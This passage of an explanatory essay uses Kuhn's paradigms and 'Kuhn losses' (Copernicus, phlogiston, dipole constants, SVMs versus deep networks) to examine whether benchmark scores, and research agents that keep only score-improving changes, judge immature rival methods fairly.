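# Immature rival paradigms, incumbent benchmarks and lost explanations

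## Paradigms, benchmarks and the question

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and evaluates experiments with little human help. Suppose a laboratory asks one to improve a program that recognizes objects in photographs. The agent writes a new learning system built on different principles and trains it for an hour. The new system labels 91 percent of the test photographs correctly and the old one labels 94 percent correctly, so the agent discards the new system and tries something else. The two scores aren't enough to tell whether that was a mistake. The old program may score 94 percent because thousands of engineers have made small adjustments to it over ten years, while nobody has adjusted the new one. Or the new idea may be bad, as most new ideas are.

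Real agents already work this way. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single language model carry out a whole research project. It proposed each change, wrote the code, ran the training, interpreted the result and kept the records. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of GPU time, it tested roughly a hundred changes to an image classifier, one at a time, keeping those that beat the current best and reverting the rest. Early on it switched off mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) rose by 0.68 percentage points without it. Later the project moved to a larger model and to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and there switching mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent re-tested its old decisions only after the researchers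 prompted it to. This is a small case, because mixup is a training setting rather than a new kind of learning system, and the dataset and model size changed together. Still, the better choice changed with the conditions, and a rule of keeping whatever currently scores best doesn't allow for that.

### Paradigms and their crises

The question is older than AI. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) described scientific fields as spending most of their time inside a paradigm, an achievement that everyone in a field recognizes and that supplies, for a while, the field's "model problems and solutions". Physicists who trained on Newton's mechanics, one such paradigm, learned from worked examples what a good problem looks like, which instruments and mathematics to use on it, and what counts as an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of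 Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists also judge the quality of new solutions against the model solution. So they first judge a rival paradigm by a standard set by the best work of the established one.

Kuhn called everyday research inside a paradigm normal science. It resembles puzzle-solving because the scientist expects a solution to exist and familiar methods to reach it. The chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes an anomaly as a result that violates the expectations the paradigm has created. Scientists mostly set anomalies aside or explain them away, and Kuhn thought this made sense, because commitment to one approach lets a field study some part of nature in a depth it would otherwise never reach. When troublesome anomalies pile up and scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can handle them, the field is in crisis. In a revolution, an incompatible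 paradigm replaces all or part of the old one.

Ptolemy's system of astronomy, developed between about 200 BC and AD 200, put a motionless Earth at the centre and moved the planets on circles whose own centres travelled on other circles. It predicted the planets' positions better than any other ancient system, though never perfectly, and for centuries astronomers adjusted the circles to remove the remaining errors. Correcting one error tended to reveal another, and the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. By the early sixteenth century, more and more of Europe's best astronomers thought the system was failing to do what it was meant to do. Copernicus, who was one of them, proposed a system with the Sun near the centre and a moving Earth.

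Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Kuhn points out that it scarcely improved predictions until Kepler reworked it more than half a century later, and that it destroyed the accepted explanation of how things move on Earth without supplying another. (Philosophers call such a lost explanation a Kuhn loss.) An astronomer in 1550 who ranked the two systems by the accuracy of their tables had no reason to switch. Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, but astronomers then had no obvious reason to take it seriously, since Earth-centred astronomy was in no trouble. Part of the difference by Copernicus's day was that the incumbent, meaning the approach that dominates a field at the time of the comparison, was in trouble.

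Kuhn concluded from cases like this that a new paradigm gains its standing by doing better on a few problems that the field regards as acute, and that its success at the start is "largely a promise". His examples come from physics, astronomy and chemistry, and most of the new paradigms in them won. They show that a new paradigm can start with a weak record and succeed later, but not how often this happens, because histories record much less about the ideas that started badly and stayed bad.

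### Model types

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, has something like paradigms too. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, call them model types, meaning families of learning systems that extract patterns from data in a similar way, such as neural networks, support vector machines or decision trees. A researcher who commits to a model type is betting, on the strength of its best successes, that more work will bring success elsewhere. When it does badly on some problem, she changes its settings or argues that it needed more data or a faster computer, much as an astronomer adjusted a circle. If enough people make the same bet, companies write software and design chips for the popular model type, and the next project on it becomes easier than a project on a rival.

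The likeness is limited because a support vector machine is a tool and makes no claims about the world. Ptolemy's astronomy did make claims about the heavens, and some of them are false if the Earth moves. Dotan and Milli observe that a model type does not seem to consist of hypotheses in the way a scientific research programme does. An engineer can use one model type on a small set of medical records and another on photographs without contradicting herself. Model types compete for people's time, computing power and money. Since a model type can't turn out to be untrue, the reason for giving up on one has to be that something else does the job better, or will.

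Kernel methods and neural networks differ on a basic point, which is how the program comes by its notion of what makes two examples alike. In a kernel method the designer decides. She picks a function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, that takes two examples and returns a number for their similarity. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for two identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels diverge, at a rate that the setting $\sigma$ controls. To put a new image $x$ into one of two classes, the program compares it with the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and adds up the results, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) + b$; the sign of the total gives the class. Training finds only the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. In the support vector machine (SVM), the best-known kernel method, it looks for the boundary that leaves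 the widest margin between the classes, with a penalty for examples on the wrong side. The mathematics is convenient, because the search has no dead ends in which a solver could get stuck, and two competent people with the same data and settings will arrive at the same classifier. On the other hand, training can't repair a badly chosen kernel. A straightforward implementation also needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, which for 60,000 images means a table of 3.6 billion numbers.

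A neural network learns from the data which inputs to treat as alike. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and puts them through a simple non-linear function: $h_{l+1} = \phi(W_l h_l + b_l)$. The weights $W_l$ start out random. For each batch of training examples, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the computer then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many thousands of rounds, the early layers of an image network typically respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to whole shapes. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best weights. The outcome depends on the number of layers, the size of each shift, the random start and many other choices, so an inexperienced researcher can easily get a poor network out of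 a good idea. Dotan and Milli note that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, also tends to need large datasets and a lot of computing. It depends heavily on graphics processors, which are chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly.

### Benchmarks

Researchers usually use a benchmark to decide which method is ahead. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a predictive benchmark into four parts, which they illustrate with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The learning problem defines what the program must predict, which in MNIST is the digit from 0 to 9 shown in a small grey image. The standard dataset has one part for training and another for evaluation. The metric scores the program's answers, in this case by the share of digits it gets right. A public leaderboard then ranks the entries by score. The best methods now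 reach about 99.87 percent on MNIST, and researchers regard it as solved.

The dataset comes in two pieces because a program could get every training image right just by memorizing it. The score is an average over the evaluation set $D_e$ alone:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the program's answer for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for any difference between them. This average is a good estimate of the error on fresh examples from the same source if the evaluation examples played no part in building the program, were drawn independently from that source, and are numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding anything more requires further assumptions and evidence for them. A score of 94 percent on one collection of photographs does not by itself measure skill at recognizing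 objects in general, much less how good the method could become.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, carries over well to many other datasets, although their accuracies do not. The ranking carried over even to a dataset that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. This supports using benchmarks to compare methods. But the models tested on that dataset were the well-known neural networks of the ImageNet years, and a stable ranking among neural networks is weak evidence about how a different type of model would rank.

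The format took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it to check whether the projects it funded were making progress. At about the same time, a graduate student, David Aha, created a public repository of datasets. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), ranking algorithms on shared test data became central to applied machine learning for decades. This practice led to a working rule that a new method must beat the best published score, the "state of the art". Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the "iron rule" of the field, borrowing the phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes top performance as a key factor in peer review. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), think that under such a rule a scientist's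 safest choice is to improve proven methods a little at a time.

Editors and reviewers do make exceptions. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, told its 2026 reviewers that a paper's value "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results". Human reviewers can act on that advice, but a research agent whose code keeps a change only when the score goes up cannot, unless somebody rewrites the code.

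A leaderboard usually records each method at one level of effort. A scaling curve shows more by plotting performance against computing power, the amount of data or the size of the model. Dotan and Milli sketch two such curves, one for a model that does better with little data and one for a model that does better with a lot, so which looks better depends on where they are compared. Autoresearch, a minimal research agent by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, makes its comparison after five minutes of training. According to *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a language model edits a training program, runs it for that long, reads the score and keeps or reverts the edit. The program under test starts as a network of roughly 50 million adjustable numbers, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), and *FML-bench* (2026) specifies that only a strict improvement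 counts.

### Three questions about a weak newcomer

People who argue about a new paradigm that scores poorly on a benchmark often treat three questions as one: is it better now, would it be better after as much work as the incumbent has had, and should anyone work on it?

A researcher can use a benchmark to test whether the new approach currently performs better, within the limits of the benchmark's data and metric. With two finished programs and a sound evaluation set, the comparison may take an afternoon.

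Finding out whether the newcomer would be better after equal work is much harder, partly because "equal" could mean several things. A laboratory can give both programs the same computing budget, or spend a week tuning the settings of each, and it should probably do both before trusting any comparison. It can't give the newcomer ten years of attention from a whole profession, or the equivalent of the software and chips developed for the incumbent. The evidence is indirect and can mislead. It might be the slope of a scaling curve, a mathematical argument about what the method can represent, or success on a small problem where the incumbent struggles.

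Whether anyone should work on an immature rival depends on its odds of success, the effort needed to try it, and how many people already work on the incumbent. A field of a thousand researchers may sensibly put five of them on an idea that will probably fail, and an engineer with a product due on Friday may be right to ignore an idea even if it will probably succeed. Philosophers of science distinguish acceptance, which is treating a theory or method as the best available now, from pursuit, which is spending research effort on it. The agent with the photographs had measured whether its new system was better now, and used the result to decide that the system deserved no more work.

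Kuhn thought that scientists in a real contest between paradigms cannot choose on the basis of present performance. They are deciding which approach should guide research on problems that neither side has solved, so the choice must rest "less on past achievement than on future promise". He wrote that the sciences would have had very few major revolutions if hard-headed people had judged every newcomer from the start by its ability to solve problems. He called the early decision a matter of faith and admitted that those who convert to a new approach on aesthetic grounds often turn out to have been misled. He gave no rule for telling beforehand which of them would be right.

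## Explanations that a successor loses

For most of a century, Copernicus's followers had no generally accepted explanation for why a stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot if the Earth is moving. Earth-centred physics explained this easily, because it held that the tower stood still. A new paradigm may still lack some of the old one's explanations even after replacing it. A comparison of two paradigms therefore has to cover what the new one leaves unexplained as well as what it adds.

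Call the set of recognized problems that a paradigm can solve or explain at a given date its coverage. Let $O$ be the coverage of the old paradigm when scientists abandon it, and $N_t$ the coverage of its successor at a later date $t$. The Kuhn loss at that date is

$$L_t = O \setminus N_t,$$

which means the problems in $O$ that are missing from $N_t$. Kuhn expected the two sets to overlap heavily but never completely. The definition needs a date because the loss can shrink as the successor matures. It also leaves the old paradigm's users to decide what belongs in $O$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, the lost item is a phenomenon that scientists of an earlier period thought they had explained, and they may well have thought so of an explanation that was false.

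Some philosophers use the term more loosely. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, applies it whenever previously standard beliefs are discarded. On that reading every revolution involves a loss by definition, since a change counts as a revolution only if people give up a standard belief. When astronomers stopped believing that the Earth stands still, they discarded a belief, but astronomy didn't necessarily lose an explanation. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing paradigms because it identifies something that the old paradigm could do and the new one can't.

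In a paper for a 1965 colloquium, printed in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Kuhn gave his impression that scientists "seldom or never" adopt a new theory unless it solves "all or almost all" of the numerical puzzles its predecessor could handle. They will sometimes, reluctantly, sacrifice explanatory power. A successor to Ptolemy's theory, for example, has to predict the planets' positions about as well as Ptolemy's did, but it may leave unexplained why stones fall. Kuhn added that almost nothing was known about what scientists will sacrifice for a new theory. Later summaries, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, state his view more firmly than he did.

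### What happens to the lost problems

A successor paradigm may lack an answer to a problem because nobody has found one yet, because scientists have given up for good on finding one, or because they no longer regard the problem as a question. It is often hard to tell which at the time.

René Descartes proposed in 1644 that a whirlpool, or vortex, of fine matter turns around the Sun and carries the planets with it. This explained why all the planets orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, since a single current carried them all. Newton's theory of 1687 removed the fluid. Under his law of gravity a planet could orbit the other way, as some comets do, and comets were among his best arguments against the vortices. Newton could calculate orbits far better than any follower of Descartes, but he had no physical explanation for the planets' common direction and attributed it to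 God's design.

Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 offered explanations for why the planets all orbit in the same direction. In Laplace's version of the nebular hypothesis, the Sun and planets condensed out of a single rotating cloud, and the planets kept its direction of rotation. Newton's own mechanics explains why they would. An explanation had been missing for roughly 70 years if one counts Kant's answer, or 110 if one counts Laplace's. The Sun has nearly all the mass of the solar system but only a small part of its angular momentum, which is hard to reconcile with Laplace's cloud, and many astronomers turned against the hypothesis around 1900 before coming to accept a revised form.

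In 1596 Kepler asked why there were exactly six planets. He answered that God had spaced their spheres with the regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, whose faces are all identical. Only five of these solids are possible, and five solids fill the gaps between six spheres, so there had to be six planets. The distances came out roughly right. In Newton's mechanics, the number of planets is just a fact about how the solar system happened to turn out. Astronomers who study planet formation do ask how many planets a disc of gas and dust is likely to produce, but they expect a range and don't look for a law that gives one number. Kepler's answer never became the standard one, so it is debatable whether astronomy suffered a Kuhn loss here. If it did, the loss is hard to regret, because William Herschel's discovery of a seventh planet in 1781 showed that there had never been exactly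 six.

Other questions have come back after scientists dropped them. Kuhn's longest example is the cause of gravity. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it didn't explain gravity by a mechanism in which particles push on particles. By the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly everyone had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter that needed no explanation. Einstein's general relativity later made the question respectable again by explaining attraction as an effect of the curvature of space and time.

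When chemists abandoned the phlogiston theory, they lost an explanation of why metals resemble one another. Eighteenth-century chemists held that whatever burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it in burning. They thought that a metal was an earthy powder (a "calx") combined with phlogiston, and that a smelter made metal by heating the powder with charcoal, which was rich in phlogiston. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals would contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that the metal was the simple substance and the calx a compound of metal and oxygen, which fitted the fact that a metal gains weight when it turns to calx. But if iron, copper and tin are separate elements with no shared ingredient, it is a coincidence that they are all shiny and all bend under a hammer. According to Kuhn, for much of the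 nineteenth century, failing to explain such qualities did not count against a chemical theory.

A chemist in 1850 could reasonably have called that explanation gone forever. Chemists never went back to phlogiston, but the question did return. According to quantum mechanics, the atoms of a metal share their outermost electrons, which move freely through the solid. This explains why metals shine and conduct electricity, and partly why they bend instead of shattering. In an ore, atoms of oxygen or sulphur hold those electrons. *Lost in Innovation*, an essay on the phlogiston episode, points out that turning an ore into metal means adding electrons, much as the older chemists had spoken of adding phlogiston. A clear example of a permanent loss is hard to find, and perhaps there can't be one, because calling a loss permanent means predicting what later scientists will do.

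### A number that went missing

The direction of the planets, the cause of gravity and the likeness of metals are all matters of qualitative explanation, so losing them is compatible with Kuhn's limit. Physics between 1912 and 1926 offers a harder test. Midwinter and Janssen (2012), in *Kuhn Losses Regained*, trace the history of a constant in the Langevin-Debye formula, which gives the electric susceptibility of a gas, or how strongly the gas responds to an electric field. A molecule such as hydrogen chloride (HCl) has a positive end and a negative end, and its dipole moment $\mu$ is the charge at each end times the distance between them. For $N$ molecules per unit of volume at temperature $T$, the formula is

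$$\chi = N\left(\alpha + C\,\frac{\mu^2}{kT}\right),$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\alpha$ covers the way the field distorts each molecule. The last term comes from the field turning the molecules towards itself while their heat keeps knocking them out of line.

In classical physics $C$ is 1/3, almost regardless of the molecule's structure. A molecule at an angle $\theta$ to a weak field $E$ has energy $-\mu E\cos\theta$, which changes the probability of that direction by a factor of about $1 + \mu E\cos\theta/kT$. Averaging $\mu\cos\theta$ over all directions with this factor gives $\mu^2E/kT$ times the average of $\cos^2\theta$. In three dimensions that average is 1/3, because the squares of the cosines along three perpendicular axes add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal averages.

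The old quantum theory, which physicists used for atoms and molecules before 1925, permitted a molecule only certain rotations, so the average no longer gave 1/3 for $C$. Wolfgang Pauli calculated $C$ as 1.54. Linus Pauling, who counted the permitted rotations in half quanta instead of whole ones, got 4.57. The new quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926 gave 1/3 again. The American physicist John Van Vleck, who published one of the four 1926 papers reporting this result, listed the values in a table.

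| Theory | $C$ | Dipole moment of HCl (in $10^{-18}$ electrostatic units) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory, whole quanta, 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory, half quanta, 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

Physicists worked out $\mu$ from the measured response of the gas, so a bigger $C$ gave them a smaller molecule, electrically speaking. (For one fixed measurement $\mu$ should go as $1/\sqrt{C}$. That reproduces 0.481 but would give about 0.28 for half quanta, so the 0.332 doesn't follow from the formula alone.)

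Physicists had plainly lost a number that was very secure in the classical theory, but nobody had measured it. Pauli reported his odd value without alarm and proposed an experiment to decide between the two theories. C. T. Zahn followed this up in 1924, but his upper limit on the moment of HCl was 6 times the classical value and 13 times Pauli's, so it excluded neither. Reliable data in favour of 1/3 seem to have arrived only after 1926. Midwinter and Janssen therefore class this as the loss of a theoretical feature that later proved correct. Kuhn's limit still holds, because the classical 1/3 was a prediction that nobody had yet checked.

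It does less well with their other case, dispersion, the way a material bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. Usually the bending increases with frequency, but in certain ranges the trend reverses. Experiments had already shown that the reversals occur around the frequencies the material absorbs, which matched the classical theories. From 1915 several physicists built theories of dispersion on Niels Bohr's model of the atom, and these put the reversals around the frequencies at which electrons circle the nucleus, which are quite different from the absorption frequencies. Bohr himself objected, and in 1922 Paul Epstein concluded that the foundations of the approach were incorrect. Physicists kept Bohr's atom anyway because it did well with spectra, the frequencies of light that atoms give off. Hendrik Kramers recovered the classical result in 1924.

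For about nine years, the leading theory of the atom got something measurable wrong that its predecessor had got right. Kuhn could have replied that one failure still leaves "almost all" of the numerical puzzles solved, or that physicists were using the old quantum theory without fully believing it. Either reply makes the limit on such losses rather loose.

Van Vleck's books suggest that scientists pay little attention to a loss until somebody has repaired it. His 1926 survey of the old quantum theory gave prominence to the trouble with dispersion, which Kramers had already fixed. It did not mention susceptibilities, although Van Vleck had discussed Pauli's paper in a student essay. In 1932, after the factor of 1/3 had been restored, he devoted a whole chapter to the old theory's failures with susceptibilities. (Kuhn wrote his doctorate under Van Vleck and interviewed him in 1963, when Van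 Vleck talked about this episode, but as far as Midwinter and Janssen know, Kuhn never used it as an example.) If Van Vleck's treatment is typical, historians' lists of losses contain too many that were later repaired.

### How much do successors lose?

The philosopher of science Heinz Post denied in 1971 that science suffers the most serious kind of loss. In *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics* he argued that an acceptable new theory must account for its predecessor's success by reducing to it wherever the predecessor was well confirmed. The usual example is relativity, which gives practically the same predictions as Newton's mechanics for anything much slower than light. Kuhn had already objected to this example because the words change their meaning between the theories. Newton's mass stays constant, while Einstein's can turn into energy. The objection seems right about the concepts,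 but it doesn't affect the agreement between the two theories' predictions at low speeds.

Larry Laudan disagreed with Post, and in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) he listed theories that had dropped their predecessors' machinery. Newton kept little of Descartes's physics, for example, and relativity dispensed with the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan had argued that science can progress even when it loses some solutions, provided that the gains outweigh them. He and Post disagree less than it appears, because much of Laudan's list consists of mechanisms and Post was defending well-confirmed results. A new theory can drop a mechanism, such as Descartes's vortices, and still predict the position of Mars.

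Kuhn's losses and Post's principle do conflict over why the planets all orbit in the same direction. Astronomers had established beyond doubt that they do, and Descartes explained it but Newton didn't. A defender of Post could answer, correctly, that nobody had ever properly confirmed the vortex theory. But this defence risks making "well confirmed" mean whatever later scientists kept, in which case Post's principle can't fail. Quantum physics does give Post some support. Midwinter and Janssen point out that Van Vleck's main mathematical techniques came from the astronomy of planetary orbits and survived both changes of theory. They think Kuhn was fascinated by losses because he tended to see only the breaks between paradigms.

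The argument over phlogiston is also partly about what counts as a loss. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, argues that chemistry lost no real scientific achievement when it dropped the substance. He grants that chemists gave up some explanatory power if phlogiston was a "principle" in the old sense, an ingredient that gives its own quality to whatever contains it, but he thinks that notion belonged to natural philosophy before chemistry became a science. On his account, working chemists used phlogiston as an idealization to keep track of burning and its reversal, and Lavoisier continued the same work with a balance. Vihalemm also reports Veli Verronen's objection that Kuhn's model cases don't come from mature sciences.

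The view that the lost explanations were never scientific has some merit. Saying that metals are metallic because they contain a metal-making ingredient explains little more than Molière's doctor did when he said that opium puts people to sleep by its sleep-inducing power. But a historian who decides afterwards that the lost explanations were never scientific will always conclude that science has lost nothing.

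Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, thinks there was more to be said for the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier's chemistry also had serious problems. Lavoisier believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, but nobody could extract any from what is now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none. He also believed that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which stores it as a weightless fluid called caloric, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. Some chemists used both theories, oxygen for questions about weight and phlogiston for what a modern chemist would call energy. Henry Cavendish, whose experiments on water Lavoisier relied on, wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained all phenomena "at least as well" as Lavoisier's theory did.

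Chang argues that chemists did not revive phlogiston because they increasingly thought of substances as built from stable components with definite weights. That picture had no place for an ingredient that served to confer properties. *Lost in Innovation* adds that explaining everything by composition left out the role of electrons and most questions of energy. Keeping phlogiston would not necessarily have helped chemists understand either sooner, and might just as easily have delayed them. Successor theories seem to lose explanations fairly often but rarely lose well-confirmed numerical results, though this did happen with dispersion.

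### Why a count of problems doesn't settle it

Kuhn thought that counting the problems each side solves might decide a contest between paradigms if both sides shared a single list of problems and a single set of standards for solving them. He held that in a real contest they never quite do. Chang makes a similar point about 1790, when chemists had no agreed measure that could combine many different phenomena into one index.

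Even an agreed list isn't enough, because some problems matter more than others. Let $s_i(P)$ be 1 if paradigm $P$ solves problem $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the importance of that problem. The paradigm's score is

$$V(P) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(P).$$

Here is a much simplified version of the dispute in chemistry, with three problems and invented weights. It ignores the changes that phlogiston's defenders made to their theory to explain the gain in weight.

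| Problem | Phlogiston | Oxygen | Assayer's weight | Metalworker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a metal gets heavier when it turns to calx | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Why metals resemble one another | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Why burning sulphur produces an acid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score for phlogiston** | | | 5 | 8 |
| **Score for oxygen** | | | 8 | 5 |

On a plain count, oxygen and phlogiston tie at two problems each. The assayer, who weighs samples for a living, prefers oxygen by 8 to 5. The metalworker, who wants to know why materials behave as they do, prefers phlogiston by the same margin. Neither is being unreasonable. The plain count isn't neutral either, because it depends on how one divides up the problems. If the likeness of metals is split into their shine, their softness under the hammer and their conduction of electricity, phlogiston wins by 4 to 2.

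If the successor solves everything the old paradigm solved and something more, it comes out ahead under any positive weighting of the problems. If it gains some solutions but loses another, a large enough weight on the lost problem puts the old paradigm ahead. Kuhn therefore thought that debates between paradigms always involve the question of which problems it is more significant to have solved, and that normal science cannot answer this question.

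An average benchmark score also has built-in weights, since it counts every test example equally and gives no weight to problems missing from the dataset.

### What machine learning gave up with the SVM

Machine-learning researchers moved from support vector machines (SVMs) to deep networks mostly after 2012, largely because of benchmark results. In the move, they lost two pieces of theory. Nobody refuted either, and an engineer who needs them can still use an SVM, but they don't apply to the networks that most of the field now works with.

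The first was the guarantee that training an SVM finds the best solution. The problem is convex, so its error surface is a single bowl, and the solver can calculate a limit on how far it is from the bottom. A neural network's error surface can have many separate valleys. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of training examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

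The second was a usable bound on generalization error, the error on fresh examples. One such bound for SVMs has a short proof. The trained boundary depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so it still classifies the removed example correctly. If a researcher leaves out each example in turn and tests the program on it, only the support vectors can produce mistakes, so the expected error is no larger than the expected share of support vectors. With 3,000 support vectors among 60,000 examples, a researcher could estimate that the error was at most about 5 percent without a test set. The guarantee was often loose, though, and people usually tuned their SVMs on held-out data anyway, so the loss was smaller than it may sound.

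For deep networks, though, the standard bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned those labels almost perfectly. Many older bounds relied on limits to what a method can memorize, but these networks could evidently memorize anything and still did well on new photographs when trained with the correct labels.

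Theorists have since recovered part of what was lost. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training turns into a kernel method. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $\theta$ all its weights together. The kernel

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

is large when a small change of weights moves the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ in the same way. In the infinite limit it stays fixed throughout training. If $r$ is the list of the network's errors on the training examples and the penalty is the squared error, then training in very small steps follows $dr/dt = -\Theta r$, where $\Theta$ is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. When that table is positive definite, which holds under mild conditions, every error shrinks exponentially to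 zero. Others soon proved similar results for networks of finite but enormous width.

A kernel that never changes restores the guaranteed optimum, but it also means the network isn't learning which inputs to treat as alike, and that learning was the reason for preferring networks to kernel methods. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2019) worked out the exact kernel for an infinitely wide image network. It classified about 77 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, about 6 percentage points fewer than the corresponding ordinary network.

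Later theories let the network's features change during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach (2018) studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer under a different scaling of the weights. They proved that, under certain conditions, if training converges, it converges to the best possible solution. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) described a similar limit for deeper networks, which led to a practical method for tuning the training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. The method does not guarantee that training will reach the best solution.

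Progress on generalization has been slower and more piecemeal. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) proved an error bound of about 16 percent for a small network on a two-class version of MNIST, where the real error was about 3 percent. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds better than random guessing for language models with as many as 70 billion parameters by compressing the models. None of these results gives the user of an ordinary network a certificate that a particular program has reached its optimum, which the SVM's user had.

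Most practitioners no longer want a guarantee of finding the best set of weights, because they found that many different sets do about equally well. They dropped the search for the best set, just as astronomers dropped Kepler's question of why there were six planets. Why networks do well on new data remained a recognized problem, as did why the planets orbit in the same direction after Newton. A leaderboard records neither loss, because it ranks programs by their scores and doesn't list proofs. A research agent that keeps whichever program scores higher could give up such a guarantee without leaving any trace of it in its records.

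## When a weak early record is a reason to stop

Even when a low score is a good reason not to use a method, it can be a poor reason to stop working on it. In 1551 the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published the *Prutenic Tables*, which people could use to work out where the planets would be on a given date. He had spent years calculating them with Copernicus's mathematics, yet he seems never to have believed that the Earth moves. Several astronomers of his generation likewise used and improved the parts of Copernicus's system that helped them calculate, while continuing to teach that the Earth stands still.

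### Acceptance and pursuit

Reinhold pursued Copernicus's theory without accepting it. Laudan emphasised the distinction between pursuit and acceptance in the 1970s, and Duerr and Fischer develop it in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025). Accepting a theory takes evidence in its favour. A scientist who pursues one states it more precisely, applies it to new cases and looks for ways to test it, none of which requires believing it. Physicists have learned a great deal from the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that can only point up or down, although they know that real magnets are more complicated.

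A benchmark score bears directly on which program to accept, since an engineer who needs one today should normally install the one that scores higher. For someone deciding whether to pursue the lower-scoring program, the score is only a clue to how good that program could become.

Kuhn gave reasons to think that a weak early record is a poor clue to whether a paradigm will fail. He held that the early versions of most new paradigms are crude, and that the evidence that later looks decisive usually arrives after the argument is over. Foucault first hung the pendulum that textbooks present as proof that the Earth turns in 1851, when astronomers were already persuaded. For some years the wave theory of light did no better than the particle theory on polarization, one of the main problems in optics. Lavoisier at first thought that oxygen was "the air itself entire", so he could not explain the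 new gases that chemists kept finding, and Joseph Priestley attacked him for it.

Kuhn allowed for exceptions but considered them extremely rare. Planck's radiation law and Bohr's atom won physicists over quickly because their numbers were so accurate. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. French resistance to the theory collapsed when the spot turned out to be there.

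How much a weak start should count against an idea depends on how often eventual winners start weakly, compared with losers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new ideas would beat the incumbent after enough work, and that 8 of those 10 start with weak scores, as do 85 of the other 90. Then 93 ideas start weakly and 8 of them are future winners, so a weak start lowers an idea's chance of winning only slightly, from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. If only 2 of the 10 winners start weakly, the chance drops to 2 in 87, or 2.3 percent.

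Suppose a proper trial of one idea takes 50 hours of computing and a success saves 1,000. The trial is worth running if the chance of success is 8.6 percent, because it saves 86 hours on average, but not if the chance is 2.3 percent, because it then saves only 23. The same weak score can justify running the trial or skipping it, depending on the real proportions, which nobody knows for any science.

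### Lakatos's leniency and Feyerabend's objection

Imre Lakatos, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 volume, tried to say what a new research programme must do to deserve more time. A research programme is a series of theories that share a core of assumptions, which researchers protect while they revise everything around it. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to facts that other people have already found.

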